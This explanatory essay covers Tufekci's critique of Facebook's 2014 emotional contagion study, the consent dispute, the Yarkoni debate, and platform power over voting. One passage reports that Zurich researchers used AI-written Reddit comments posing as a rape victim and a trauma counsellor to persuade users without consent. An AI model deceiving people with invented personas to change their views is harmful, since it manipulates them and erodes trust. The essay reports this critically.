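# Zeynep Tufekci on Facebook's 2014 emotional contagion study and the power of platforms

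## What did Facebook do to its users, and had they consented?

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw on the site to find out whether the emotions in their friends' posts would spread to them, a process psychologists call emotional contagion. Nobody told the users. In June 2014, Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, published the results with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. Their paper, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), and by the end of the month the experiment was a public scandal.

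Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist then at the University of North Carolina and now at Princeton, writes about how digital technology changes politics and public life. Within days of the outcry, on 29 June 2014, she published the essay *Facebook and Engineering the Public*, in which she treated the missing consent as less important than Facebook's standing power over its users.

### The experiment

The News Feed is Facebook's main page, where users see some of what their friends have posted. The New York Times reported in 2014 that Facebook had about 1,500 items it could display at a typical login and showed about 300 of them. A ranking algorithm chooses which items appear, and *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) describes how Facebook keeps adjusting that algorithm by experiment. The usual method is the A/B test, in which a company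 shows randomly chosen users different versions of something and compares what they do. Kramer and colleagues presented their study as an A/B test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January. Facebook randomly selected participants, by user ID, from people who viewed the site in English, and ran two tests at once. In one, software withheld some of their friends' positive posts, and in the other, some of the negative posts. No researcher read the posts. The software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a positive list and negative if it contained at least one from a negative list, so a post could be both. The lists came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists use to score the emotional content of text.

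For each participant, Facebook set a fixed probability, between 10% and 90%, that the software would omit any given post of the targeted kind when the feed loaded. An omitted post could still appear the next time the feed loaded, and it stayed on the friend's own page. Facebook did not filter private messages.

Removing posts from a feed might itself change how people write, so each test had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random, regardless of emotion. The tests needed separate control groups because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. A person who lost 10% of positive posts had to be compared with someone who lost 4.68% of all posts, and a person who lost 10% of negative posts with someone who lost 2.24%. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update during the week. In the week before,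 the groups had not differed measurably in the emotional words they used.

Kramer and colleagues measured contagion by the share of positive and negative words in what people then wrote. All four comparisons came out in the direction they had predicted:

| Posts withheld | Words counted | Change against control (percentage points) | Per 10,000 words | t | Printed d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | 10 fewer | −5.63 | 0.02 |
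| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 4 more | 2.71 | 0.001 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | 7 fewer | −5.51 | 0.02 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 6 more | 2.19 | 0.008 |

People also wrote less. Those shown fewer positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their controls, and those shown fewer negative posts wrote 99.7%. The analysis used percentages because a plain count of positive words would have confused a change in tone with a change in how much people wrote.

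### How large the effects were

The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. By convention a d of 0.2 is small, and the largest effects here were a tenth of that. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who defended the study, calculated in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* that an equal effect on height would make American men about one twentieth of an inch taller. Pew Research Center explained in *Facebook's experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) that with samples this big, even trivial differences pass the standard tests of significance.

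The roughly 620,000 participants who posted something wrote about 122 million words, or about 200 each. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in 200 words is a fifth of a word, so every five people who had positive posts withheld from their feeds wrote about one fewer positive word between them over the week. This is approximate because the regression gave more weight to people who had more posts withheld, and it averaged each person's percentage instead of pooling everybody's words. It matches Kramer's own summary of one emotional word fewer per thousand. The calculation doesn't settle whether changes this small matter once a company can make them across a whole population, though the researchers thought they did.

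Two of the printed statistics look like misprints. For two groups of equal size, d is roughly 2t/√N, where t is the test statistic and N is the total number of people. Here N is about 310,000, so √N is about 557. The formula reproduces three of the four printed values of d, but for the rise in negative words, where t = 2.71, it gives 0.01, ten times the printed 0.001. The other apparent misprint is the P value for the rise in positive words. Kramer and colleagues printed P < 0.003, but a t of 2.19 corresponds to a P value of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in a hundred. The main result survives both corrections, but Kramer and colleagues later cited 0.001 as their smallest effect, and the evidence that people use more positive words when they see fewer negative posts is weaker than the printed P value implies.

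A larger difficulty is that the words people write are not the feelings they have. Robinson Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, cited an example from the psychologist John Grohol in which the word-counting program finds "happy" in "I am not happy" and scores the sentence as partly positive. Such errors should affect treated and control groups about equally, so they would tend to obscure a difference more than create one. Yarkoni's objection is more serious. Someone who logs in to post about a wonderful day at the beach and sees that an acquaintance's father has just died may well decide not to post out of tact, with no change of mood. Very few such decisions would be enough to produce effects of this size.

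Kramer and colleagues argued that LIWC scores correlate with people's own reports of well-being and with physiological measures, and that simple mimicry could not explain why removing negative posts led to more positive words. Neither argument rules out that some users wrote fewer cheerful words out of tact, which is not mimicry either. Other evidence is thin. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* found no significant relation between the share of positive or negative words in people's status updates and the severity of their depression, but that comparison had only 29 Facebook users, and depression is different from a week's mood. The experiment is good evidence that the feed changed what people wrote, but it did not directly measure what they felt.

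### The dispute over consent

Informed consent is agreement to take part in research, given by someone who knows what the research involves. In the United States, the requirement comes mainly from the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects human research subjects. Its current wording, in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires researchers to tell people that a study is research and to explain its purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks. Researchers must also say that anyone may refuse or drop out without penalty. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee at the university or similar institution, reviews the plan before the work begins.

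Kramer and colleagues addressed consent in two sentences. They wrote that software had classified the posts and no researcher had seen any text, so the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy. Every user agrees to that policy before opening an account, they said, "constituting informed consent for this research".

The policy was a poor foundation for that claim. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, pointed out in *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)* that the September 2011 version, in force during the experiment, did not mention using people's data for research, testing or analysis. Facebook added those words in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Vincent (2014), in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*, reported the company's reply that users had consented under its policy whether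 or not it used the word "research". EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, on 3 July 2014. Even a policy with a general clause about research would not have told users the purpose, procedure or duration of a particular study, or given them a way to decline it.

University review did not fill the gap either. The law professor James Grimmelmann compared the various accounts in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), and they are hard to reconcile. Cornell stated on 30 June that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never user data. Its IRB had therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research and that the university's programme for protecting research subjects did not need to review the study. Yet the paper's authorship note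 credits all three authors with designing the research. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, told journalists that the authors had said Cornell's board approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset".

It matters when the Cornell researchers became involved, because if they helped plan the experiment, the data did not exist yet. Cornell acknowledged "initial discussions" but did not date them. The journalism scholar Jay Rosen writes in PressThink's *Why do they give us tenure?* that Facebook's researchers decided in 2012 to test whether friends' good news makes people feel worse, and then contacted Hancock. The experiment began on 11 January 2012, so either the planning was very quick or Rosen's date is imprecise.

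Under its own rules, the journal asked for IRB approval and a statement that participants had given informed consent. Fiske had chaired an IRB for a decade and was uneasy, but judged that PNAS should not second-guess Cornell's board. In July the editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published a notice about the paper, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). He noted that PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule, that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. He still called it "a matter of concern" that the collection might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

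Kramer had by then apologised in a public Facebook post of 29 June, which SmartCompany, an Australian business site, reprinted in full. He wrote that his team had wanted to examine the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and had also been concerned that friends' negativity might keep people away from Facebook. He was sorry for how the paper had described the research and for the worry it had caused, and conceded that the study's contribution to research might not have been worth the upset.

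A further complication is that American rules do not always demand consent. The version in force in 2012, which the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces, let an IRB waive it on four conditions:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects
- the waiver will not adversely affect their rights and welfare
- the research could not practicably be carried out without the waiver
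- whenever appropriate, the subjects receive additional pertinent information afterwards

Yarkoni thought that many boards would have granted a waiver here. He has a fair case on risk, because the rule defines minimal risk by comparison with ordinary daily life, and filtering is an ordinary part of using Facebook. But nobody could be sure beforehand how large the effect would be, and the paper mentions no attempt to leave out people who were already in distress. The study looks weakest on the fourth condition. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2020), in *Unexpected expectations*, analysed 2,790 reader comments on news articles about the experiment and found that people repeatedly asked whether they had been in it, which they had no way of finding out. Hancock himself later argued for telling users after an experiment and giving them someone to contact.

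A board has to decide whether to waive consent and document its decision. No board did this for the study, so whether one would have granted a waiver is unknown.

### Where the gap stands now

Facebook revised its own procedures first. *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), Grimmelmann's running list of documents on The Laboratorium, includes a new research policy dated 2 October 2014, under the name of the executive Mike Schroepfer. The New York Times wrote that the company promised "a deeper review" of user research; Mashable reported a day later that legal experts were unimpressed. In *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik suggests that the outcry may have helped bring about the ethical review process that Facebook later described in print. Facebook decides which research goes through this internal process and can change the process at will.

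Federal research rules still do not cover this kind of experiment. The Justice Department's version of the Common Rule, in eCFR's *To what does this policy apply?* (in a part of the federal code last amended in May 2026), applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It normally does not apply to a company that tests its own users at its own expense. The 2018 revision added a fifth condition for waiving consent, about identifiable data, but did not extend the rule to such companies. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which an ordinary A/B test on a product is not. If Facebook had kept its results to itself, no journal policy would have applied and there would have been no university board to ask. Consumer law against deception still applies, and the Common Rule allows states to add their own protections.

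A similar dispute arose in 2025, this time over an experiment run by university researchers rather than the platform. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025), the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reported more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Ho (2025) reported that the forum's volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards, when the researchers wrote to them as a "disclosure step" in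 the study.

The researchers, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. This is close to the reasoning behind the waiver conditions, although Swiss researchers do not usually answer to an American IRB. Unlike Facebook's experiment, the study had university approval, but Casey Fiesler, one of the three scholars who had analysed the comments on the Facebook study, still called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Inventing a rape survivor is also a more active deception than leaving a post out of a feed.

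The University of Zurich at first said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, though it formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then announced that the results would not be published and that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators did not object to research itself and said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They noted that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

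## What did Tufekci object to, and what was the other side's case?

Most of the argument in the summer of 2014 was about whether Facebook had needed its users' consent and whether a scientific journal should have published the results. Tufekci (2014) left both questions to others in *Facebook and Engineering the Public*. The essay, subtitled "It's not what's published (or not), but what's done", was a reply to the psychologist Tal Yarkoni's defence of the study. She quotes only one of his arguments, so the others are summarized first.

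### Yarkoni's defence

Yarkoni's first post, *In defense of Facebook*, disputed press reports that the company had deliberately made thousands of people sad. He called the effect tiny and said critics had misunderstood the procedure, since Facebook had removed emotional posts and added none. People were already reading about births, deaths and break-ups on the site every day, so he couldn't see how replacing some of that with neutral material put anybody at risk.

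He also doubted that "manipulation" meant much here, because the News Feed had never been neutral. A full list of friends' activity would overwhelm people and a random sample would bore them, so Facebook picks what will keep them on the site, and every change to its choices alters their experience. In a comment under a hostile article in The New Atlantis, he asked whether critics would also call it unethical if the ranking turned out to have favoured cheerful posts all along, and whether they would then ask for more gloomy ones.

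Tufekci picked out Yarkoni's next argument, which was that everybody tries to change other people's behaviour. Your mother wants you to eat more broccoli, he wrote, your friends want you to get drunk with them and your boss wants you to take fewer breaks. Yarkoni thought influence should be judged by whether it serves your interests or works against them. A company that experiments on its users to make money may also improve their lives, he argued, and Facebook would probably be less pleasant to use without such experiments. He considered basic research a better motive than getting people to click on advertisements, and said that anyone who still objected could close their account.

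His last argument was that web companies would never give up experiments, since their business depended on them, but could easily stop publishing the results. If Facebook were punished for one published study, scientists would lose a rich source of data on human behaviour, and future experiments would happen "in the dark", where nobody outside the companies could learn of them or complain.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who wrote the article in The New Atlantis, found weak points in this defence. He argued that hiding a post can do harm even if nothing upsetting replaces it. If a friend writes that she is having a hard time and Facebook doesn't show you the post, she may be hurt that you never answered. He also argued that manipulating people usually means changing their behaviour covertly, which a mother who openly recommends broccoli isn't doing. And he compared the appeal to small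 effects to excusing a gunman because he missed. Yarkoni answered that he had given the effect size to convey how big the effect was, not as a moral defence.

### Tufekci's reply

Reading the passage on friends and bosses, Tufekci was struck that a researcher could treat this kind of power as "no big deal". In the full text, which she reposted on her blog, technosociology, on 2 July, she never explicitly says how a company differs from a friend, but her account of what companies had recently become able to do implies the difference. They could work out people's personalities, vulnerabilities and social ties from data without asking them anything, which she calls modelling, and without their knowing that the company had the answers. They could also run random experiments to find out what influences people. A friend who wants someone to join him at the bar has no comparable tools and can only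 try to persuade people he knows. Older mass persuasion was clumsy too, since a political campaign had to aim at a type such as the "soccer mom", which never really fitted anyone.

The imbalance of knowledge Tufekci describes is a problem for Yarkoni's test of whether influence serves your interests. You can judge your mother's motives because you know her and can see what she is doing. A Facebook user in January 2012 could not see which posts were missing, let alone why, so could not apply the test. Tufekci doesn't make this argument herself, but it is a better answer to Yarkoni than her remark that corporations exist to sell us things, which he would have accepted.

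Tufekci and Yarkoni agreed on the facts about secrecy. Tufekci expected Facebook to keep experimenting "daily and hourly" whether or not it published. She thought that if the scandal scared the company out of publishing, the main losers would be its own researchers, who wanted papers in good journals. Yarkoni concluded that critics should leave the published study alone, while Tufekci concluded that publication was the wrong thing to argue about. Her essay also quotes another defender, unnamed in the repost, who asked why publishing one test is worse than knowing nothing of "thousands of invisible tests". She rejected that choice, arguing that researchers could keep discussing what platforms are able to do, whatever happened to this paper or later ones.

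Tufekci, though, plays down how much less evidence outside critics would have if companies published nothing. The public learned of the emotion experiment because Facebook published it, and her own evidence that the company could alter voting came from a study in *Nature*. Yarkoni also cites a paper on Facebook and voter turnout to show how ordinary such influence had become.

Tufekci wrote mainly for other academics. She thought they were one of the few groups left with both the expertise to understand this research and the independence to criticise it, so they above all should not be indifferent to it. In his post *The politics of facebook*, fellow sociologist Carrigan called her essay the best thing he had read on the controversy, and worried that one contentious study would distract people from something Facebook did every day. In *Zeynep Tufekci* (2018), an interview for the American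 documentary series Frontline, she said that an academic in her field could triple or quadruple her salary by joining one of the companies, and that warnings from those who stayed outside as watchdogs mostly went unheeded.

Academic independence was less secure in this case than the essay suggests. Two of the study's three authors had worked on it at Cornell. Jacobs suspected that Yarkoni, whose laboratory at the University of Texas developed methods for handling large-scale psychological data, had a reason to sympathise with companies that held so much of it. Yarkoni replied in his comments in The New Atlantis that he had never taken money or data from industry or collaborated with anyone at a social media company.

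Tufekci responded on Twitter on 4 August 2014 to the advice that people close their Facebook accounts, though not to Yarkoni in particular. She wrote that without Facebook she would lose touch with politics in the Middle East and North Africa, and students would lose touch with college life. Cyborgology's *Don't Opt Out, Take Back* (2014) reproduced the tweet and compared the advice to telling people whose homes have only one road out to use a different road.

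On 2 July Tufekci told the radio programme The World that she also worried about scandals like this one because every misstep by Facebook gave authoritarian propaganda more material. In parts of the Middle East, she said, people used Facebook as if it were the whole internet, and many organised protests on it. Governments that couldn't shut down such a popular site tried to make social media look dangerous instead, and she named Vladimir Putin in Russia and Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono in Indonesia among the politicians talking this way. She could criticise the company's opaque algorithms and disapprove of the campaign against it on the same day.

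### Control by seduction

Tufekci calls this power Gramscian, after Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who argued that ruling classes keep power by winning consent as well as by force. She says powerful institutions nudge people in many small ways towards the behaviour the institutions want. They rely on seduction, which she thinks works much better than fear. She argues that, short of deep totalitarianism, legitimacy, consent and acquiescence control people more strongly than torture does, and that a society living in fear can't run a smooth market economy.

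She offers no evidence for the comparison, and the label fits loosely. Gramsci was interested in beliefs that people learn from schools, churches and newspapers, hold openly, and take for common sense. Someone who unknowingly sees a few less cheerful posts in their feed hasn't come to accept any such belief. In both cases, though, people don't resist because they don't feel forced.

The passage uses the word "consent" for a means of control, and the word appears nowhere else in the essay. The dispute over informed consent is not part of her argument. She mentions the debates about the study's ethics, publication, effect size and quality, calls them good discussions and moves on. She would still have worried if every user in the experiment had signed a consent form, because Facebook would still have had the data and the ability to experiment. Other researchers also had concerns beyond the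 study. Data & Society (2014), a research institute in New York, collected responses from its members, including one by Micah Sifry titled *Why Facebook's 'Voter Megaphone' Is the Real Manipulation to Worry About*.

### Errors and second thoughts

On 1 July Yarkoni published a second post, *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, and withdrew part of the first. He had been fairly sure that most people knew websites were constantly experimenting on them. After reading reactions for two days, he accepted that a surprising number had not known, and that the controversy might do some good by making them aware. This weakens his case more than he acknowledged, because people who didn't know about the experiments had not accepted them by staying on the site, and it is hard to call a backlash purely counterproductive if it informs the public.

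He still thought it was a mistake to go after one of the few companies that published any of its findings. But he denied wanting companies to do as they liked with people's data. In his first post he had called regulation against undue influence on users unenforceable and "kind of silly". Now he wanted a single set of rules for consumer data in both research and business. Companies would have to explain clearly how they use data, offer an opt-out where possible and let users get a report of how their data had been used. In return, academics could use data collected on those terms for any research, as long as the data no longer identified anyone.

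Tufekci said less about regulation in July 2014 than the study's defender did. In her essay, she asks researchers to care and to speak up, but she proposes no regulation and doesn't say what Facebook should stop doing or who should make it stop.

She also wrote, mistakenly, that an IRB had approved the research because Facebook did such things every day. Cornell said its board had found that no review was needed. Yarkoni had also believed the study was approved, based on reports of an interview with the journal's editor, but he corrected himself on 1 July. Tufekci repeated the claim when she reposted her piece a day later. Her argument doesn't depend on it, since both sides took for granted that Facebook experimented constantly. But it wrongly implies that a university board had considered Facebook's everyday experiments and found them acceptable.

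### Consent to what nobody can foresee

Tufekci returned to the issue of consent in 2018, this time in relation to data collection. She argued that a company may draw conclusions from data that nobody could have listed when the user agreed to its collection. The 2012 experiment was different because Facebook could have described it in a sentence and asked people to agree to it.

Her first example was Strava, a fitness app that had published a map of its users' runs and walks, made from some three trillion GPS points. In January 2018 security analysts showed that the map revealed the locations of American military bases, because soldiers used the app. In a New York Times column of 30 January, which Gulf News also ran as *How data breach can profile and track you down*, she gave two reasons why consent fails in such cases. First, even a company acting in good faith can't warn people about risks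 it doesn't foresee, and Strava surely hadn't meant to expose a possible CIA site in Mogadishu. Second, machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data, can infer sensitive facts from trivial records. Researchers had used Facebook "likes" to infer people's sexual orientation, drug use and political views. Even someone with access to the code and the data can't tell which items combined to produce a given result. She concluded that privacy resembles clean air or safe drinking water, a public good that "millions of individual choices" cannot protect.

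The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke seven weeks later. A voter-profiling company had obtained data on about 50 million people through a Facebook personality quiz that only about 270,000 had installed. Paul Grewal, a Facebook lawyer, said that "everyone involved gave their consent", much as the company had pointed to its data policy in 2014. Tufekci (2018), in *Facebook's Surveillance Machine*, replied that only somebody who read all the fine print might have noticed that friends could hand over their data. Even a user who had explicitly agreed to the transfer, she argued, would have to keep up with academic research on what algorithms can infer from likes, and new applications appeared every day. Consent to continuing collection could therefore be "neither fully informed nor truly consensual", especially as nobody could withdraw it in practice. Facebook also kept profiles of people who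 had never joined the site and had agreed to nothing.

In a column of 9 April she proposed the kind of rules that her 2014 essay had lacked. Marginal Revolution's *Zeynep Tufekci’s Facebook solution* (2018) quotes four:

- companies could collect personal data, and target individuals, only if people had clearly opted in
- people could see all the data a company held on them, including what it had inferred
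- companies could use data only for listed purposes and for a set time, after which it would expire
- the law would regulate the use of data in aggregate, because bargains that make sense for each person can add up to a public harm

The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote the post, called the column overconfident and under-argued. He said companies could not disclose their software's inferences, because often nobody understands how it reaches them. He argued that listing every purpose would produce more long notices that no one reads, and that governments, which would do the regulating, had a poor record on privacy themselves. He also complained that she gave no real example of harm from aggregate data.

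The Strava column had supplied one. Cowen's point about inferences starts from something Tufekci had said herself, but it proves less than he thought, because a company can show someone that its software marked them as probably depressed even if it can't explain how the software did so. His point about notices was stronger. The opt-in rule is hard to reconcile with her own view that individual choices can't protect privacy. Of the four rules, the one on aggregate use fits that view best, but it is also the vaguest. Cowen also asked whether regulation would entrench the biggest companies. The New York Times' *We Already Know How to Protect Ourselves From Facebook*, the column he was criticising, grants that companies like Facebook would adapt most easily, and suggests letting people take their data to a competitor in a format that other services can read.

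Tufekci (2019) applied the argument to a whole neighbourhood in an expert affidavit for a Toronto law firm. Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, planned to build a district called Quayside on the city's waterfront and fill it with sensors. It would put up notices about data collection in public places. Tufekci called these notices decrees because passers-by could not refuse. Residents could in principle refuse data collection in their homes, but Sidewalk Labs meant to use data to run the buses, charge for rubbish and bring neighbours together for meetings. It didn't explain in its documents how anyone could opt out without losing these services. It also didn't address visitors, or children, who cannot consent.

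Even willing residents might not know what they were agreeing to. She noted that in 2017 researchers had used more than 40,000 Instagram photos to pick out signs of depression in a group of 166 users, and their software did better than people who rated the same kind of pictures. Tufekci herself studied privacy for a living, but had only just discovered, by accident, that Google had compiled a list of her purchases from her email. She was more cautious here than in her columns, writing that informed consent to data collection on this scale "may not be possible".

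One reply is that informed consent has never required a complete list of outcomes. Under American research rules, researchers must disclose foreseeable risks, and patients join drug trials whose results nobody knows. People could agree to uncertainty if companies were honest about it, and in the Strava column Tufekci herself asks for "clear warnings about what the company does and does not know". But a patient can leave a trial, and Tufekci's complaint is that data collection continues and nobody can recall data that has already gone out.

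In the affidavit, Tufekci also describes a problem that better warnings would not solve. She imagines a company that matches residents' walking patterns with their visits to therapists to learn how walking predicts depression. The company then deletes all the original data and uses what it has learned on people elsewhere in the world. Even if the residents agreed to every step, they could not consent on behalf of those people.

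## How could tests and data give a platform power over the public, and does the evidence show it?

Tufekci's essay on the Facebook study only sketched how a company could gain power over the public. She set out the mechanism in *Engineering the public*, a paper about political campaigns published in the online journal First Monday in July 2014. On technosociology, she called the paper a "much longer version of this argument". She uses the term computational politics for the use of large datasets, modelling and experiments to persuade or mobilise voters, and argues that the platforms that campaigns now depend on could do the same for themselves.

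There is good evidence that a platform can shift people's behaviour slightly, and reasonable evidence that it could do so without their noticing. The published experiments do not show that any platform has done it on purpose for political ends.

### From data to influence

Tufekci describes six developments, each of which makes the next more useful. The first is the data people leave behind when they search, shop, click "like" or carry a phone, which can be collected without interviewing them. These records are too large and messy for anyone to read, so the second development is software that can store them and find patterns in text, pictures and links between friends. The third is modelling, which a campaign can use to estimate from those patterns how somebody votes, or whether they are wavering.

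A campaign that knows a voter is wavering still has to decide what to tell them. Tufekci points to behavioural science, which studies how people make decisions and finds that they often do so without weighing arguments. It suggests which messages might work on whom, but these are guesses until somebody tests them. Online, a campaign can run an A/B test on thousands of people, keep the best version and start again the same day. People's reactions also become new data for the models.

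The last development is the rise of platforms that own both the data and the ranking algorithm, which outsiders can't inspect. A campaign has to buy or borrow access to the public, while a platform can carry out every step itself and then decide who sees the result.

Tufekci calls this the reverse of the Panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Prisoners could see the central watchtower but not whether a guard was looking at them, so they would behave as if one always were. Computational politics instead works better if people forget they are being watched, because then they have no reason to hide what they like or to distrust a message that suits them.

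The steps need separate evidence. A model can correctly predict someone's party even if knowing it doesn't make any message more persuasive, and a test can identify the best of many messages even if that message barely works.

### The Obama campaign's web page

Tufekci's example of testing comes from Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. In December 2007 its website opened with a page asking visitors to sign up by email. In *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment*, Siroker (2010) describes how he tested the page as the campaign's director of analytics. He combined four buttons with six images or videos to make 24 versions, and software showed each of 310,382 visitors one of them at random, or about 13,000 people per version. The original page got 8.26% of visitors to sign up. The best-performing version, a family photograph with a "Learn More" button, got 11.6%, a 40% increase. Campaign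 staff had strongly favoured one of the videos, but every video did worse than every still image.

About 10 million people signed up through the page during the campaign. Siroker calculated that the original version would have brought in only 7.12 million, so he credited the test with an extra 2.88 million email addresses, 288,000 volunteers and $60 million in donations.

Tufekci cautions that these gains are a maximum. The sign-up difference is much too large to be chance, but the projection assumes that it lasted for the rest of the campaign, while Obama went from trailing in the polls to winning the presidency. It also assumes that people who signed up only because the page was better gave as much money and time as everyone else. Siroker also had a commercial interest, since his post advertises the testing software he went on to develop. The test illustrates only part of Tufekci's mechanism,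 because the campaign was looking for one page to show everybody and did not model individuals.

### Reminding one side to vote

In Tufekci's hypothetical about elections, a platform whose owners prefer one candidate could identify that candidate's supporters and show a "go vote" message mainly to them. The message would be accurate and public-spirited, and nobody who received it would see anything wrong. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described the same scenario in The New Republic.

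Both were responding to an experiment that Facebook ran on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, reported the results. One of them was Adam Kramer, later the lead author of the contagion study. They randomly divided the adult American users who visited the site that day into three groups:

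- 60,055,176 people saw a message at the top of their News Feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it and pictures of up to six friends who had
- 611,044 people saw the same message without the pictures
- 613,096 people saw no message

The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no message, with a standard error of 0.17 points. The message without faces made no measurable difference, although that estimate was less precise. For each close friend who had received the message with faces, a person was 0.224 points more likely to vote, while more distant friends had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through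 their friends, together 0.14% of the voting-age population.

Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already trying to reach most potential voters. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) separated two parts of the original treatment, the banner at the top of the page and the feed stories about friends who had voted. They assigned 96% of users to both, 1% to neither and the rest to one or the other, and matched about 15 million users to voting records in 13 states.

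Turnout was 74.08% with both treatments and 73.91% with neither, a gap that could be due to chance. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 to make the comparison more precise, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the treatments led 90,000 more people to vote directly and another 180,000 through close friends. This supports the 2010 result only weakly, because the interval comes close to zero. The sample also included people who never logged in that day, which would make the effect look smaller.

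### A worked example

Tufekci cites research in which people's Facebook "likes" predicted whether they were Democrats or Republicans with 85% accuracy. Suppose a platform uses such predictions to show the message only to 10 million likely supporters of one party. If the message raises their turnout by 0.39 percentage points, 39,000 more people vote. If 85% of them, or 33,150, vote for the favoured party and the other 5,850 vote for its opponent, the favoured party gains a net 27,300 votes.

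The answer depends heavily on which estimate of the effect is used:

| Assumed effect of the message | Extra voters | Net votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 points for everyone, as in 2010 | 39,000 | 27,300 |
| 0.24 points for everyone, as in 2012 | 24,000 | 16,800 |
| 0.39 points, but only for people like those matched to voting records in 2010 | 10,000 | 7,000 |

The last row applies the same caution as Bond and colleagues. An effect of 0.39 points on 60 million people would be 234,000 votes, but they estimated 60,000 because they counted only the kind of user they could match to a record. Sampling error also makes the 2010 effect uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, so the 27,300 votes could be anywhere from 4,000 to 51,000.

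All these figures assume that supporters of both parties respond equally to the message and that everyone the model misclassifies supports the other party. They also treat 85% as the share of people the model classifies correctly. In the original study, by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, it was the chance that the model would correctly tell apart a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican. Classifying people one at a time is harder, and a model of that quality might get about 77% right, which would reduce the first estimate to about 21,000. But a platform could target only the people it was surest about.

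The example also leaves out friends, who accounted for most of the estimated effect in both elections. Including them would raise the total, but the net gain would rise by less because some close friends support the other party.

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Even 7,000 net votes would have reversed the result if enough of them had been in Florida. Most elections are not so close. Epstein, Tyagi and Wang (2023), in *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, calculate that reminders sent only to Hillary Clinton's supporters in 2016 might have gained her more than 450,000 votes, against a combined losing margin of 79,646 in the three states that decided the election. That estimate looks too high, because Facebook's message went to nearly everyone in the 2012 presidential election and the published estimate was 270,000 extra votes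 for both parties together. Clinton's extra votes would also have been spread across the country, mostly in states where they would not have changed the result.

### The argument from scale

Kramer and colleagues used similar reasoning at the end of the contagion paper. They wrote that an effect of d = 0.001 "at Facebook's scale is not negligible", because in early 2013 it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates every day. The corrected figure of 0.01 would strengthen the point. Yarkoni's defence had relied on the effects being small, but Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects matter at this scale.

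But almost any effect becomes a large number when multiplied by all of Facebook's users, so the total alone doesn't show that it matters. An election has a threshold, so a few hundred votes can change who governs even if no voter was influenced much. Cheerful words have no such threshold. If every five people together write one fewer of them in a week, the total is large, but nobody's week is necessarily much worse. The argument from scale is therefore stronger for Tufekci's hypothetical election than for the experiment that caused the scandal. It would apply to emotions if the small average hid a large effect on a few vulnerable people, which the contagion paper did not examine.

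Scale also makes effects hard to rule out. An experiment on 20,000 people can easily miss a change of a third of a percentage point, about the size of the voting message's effect.

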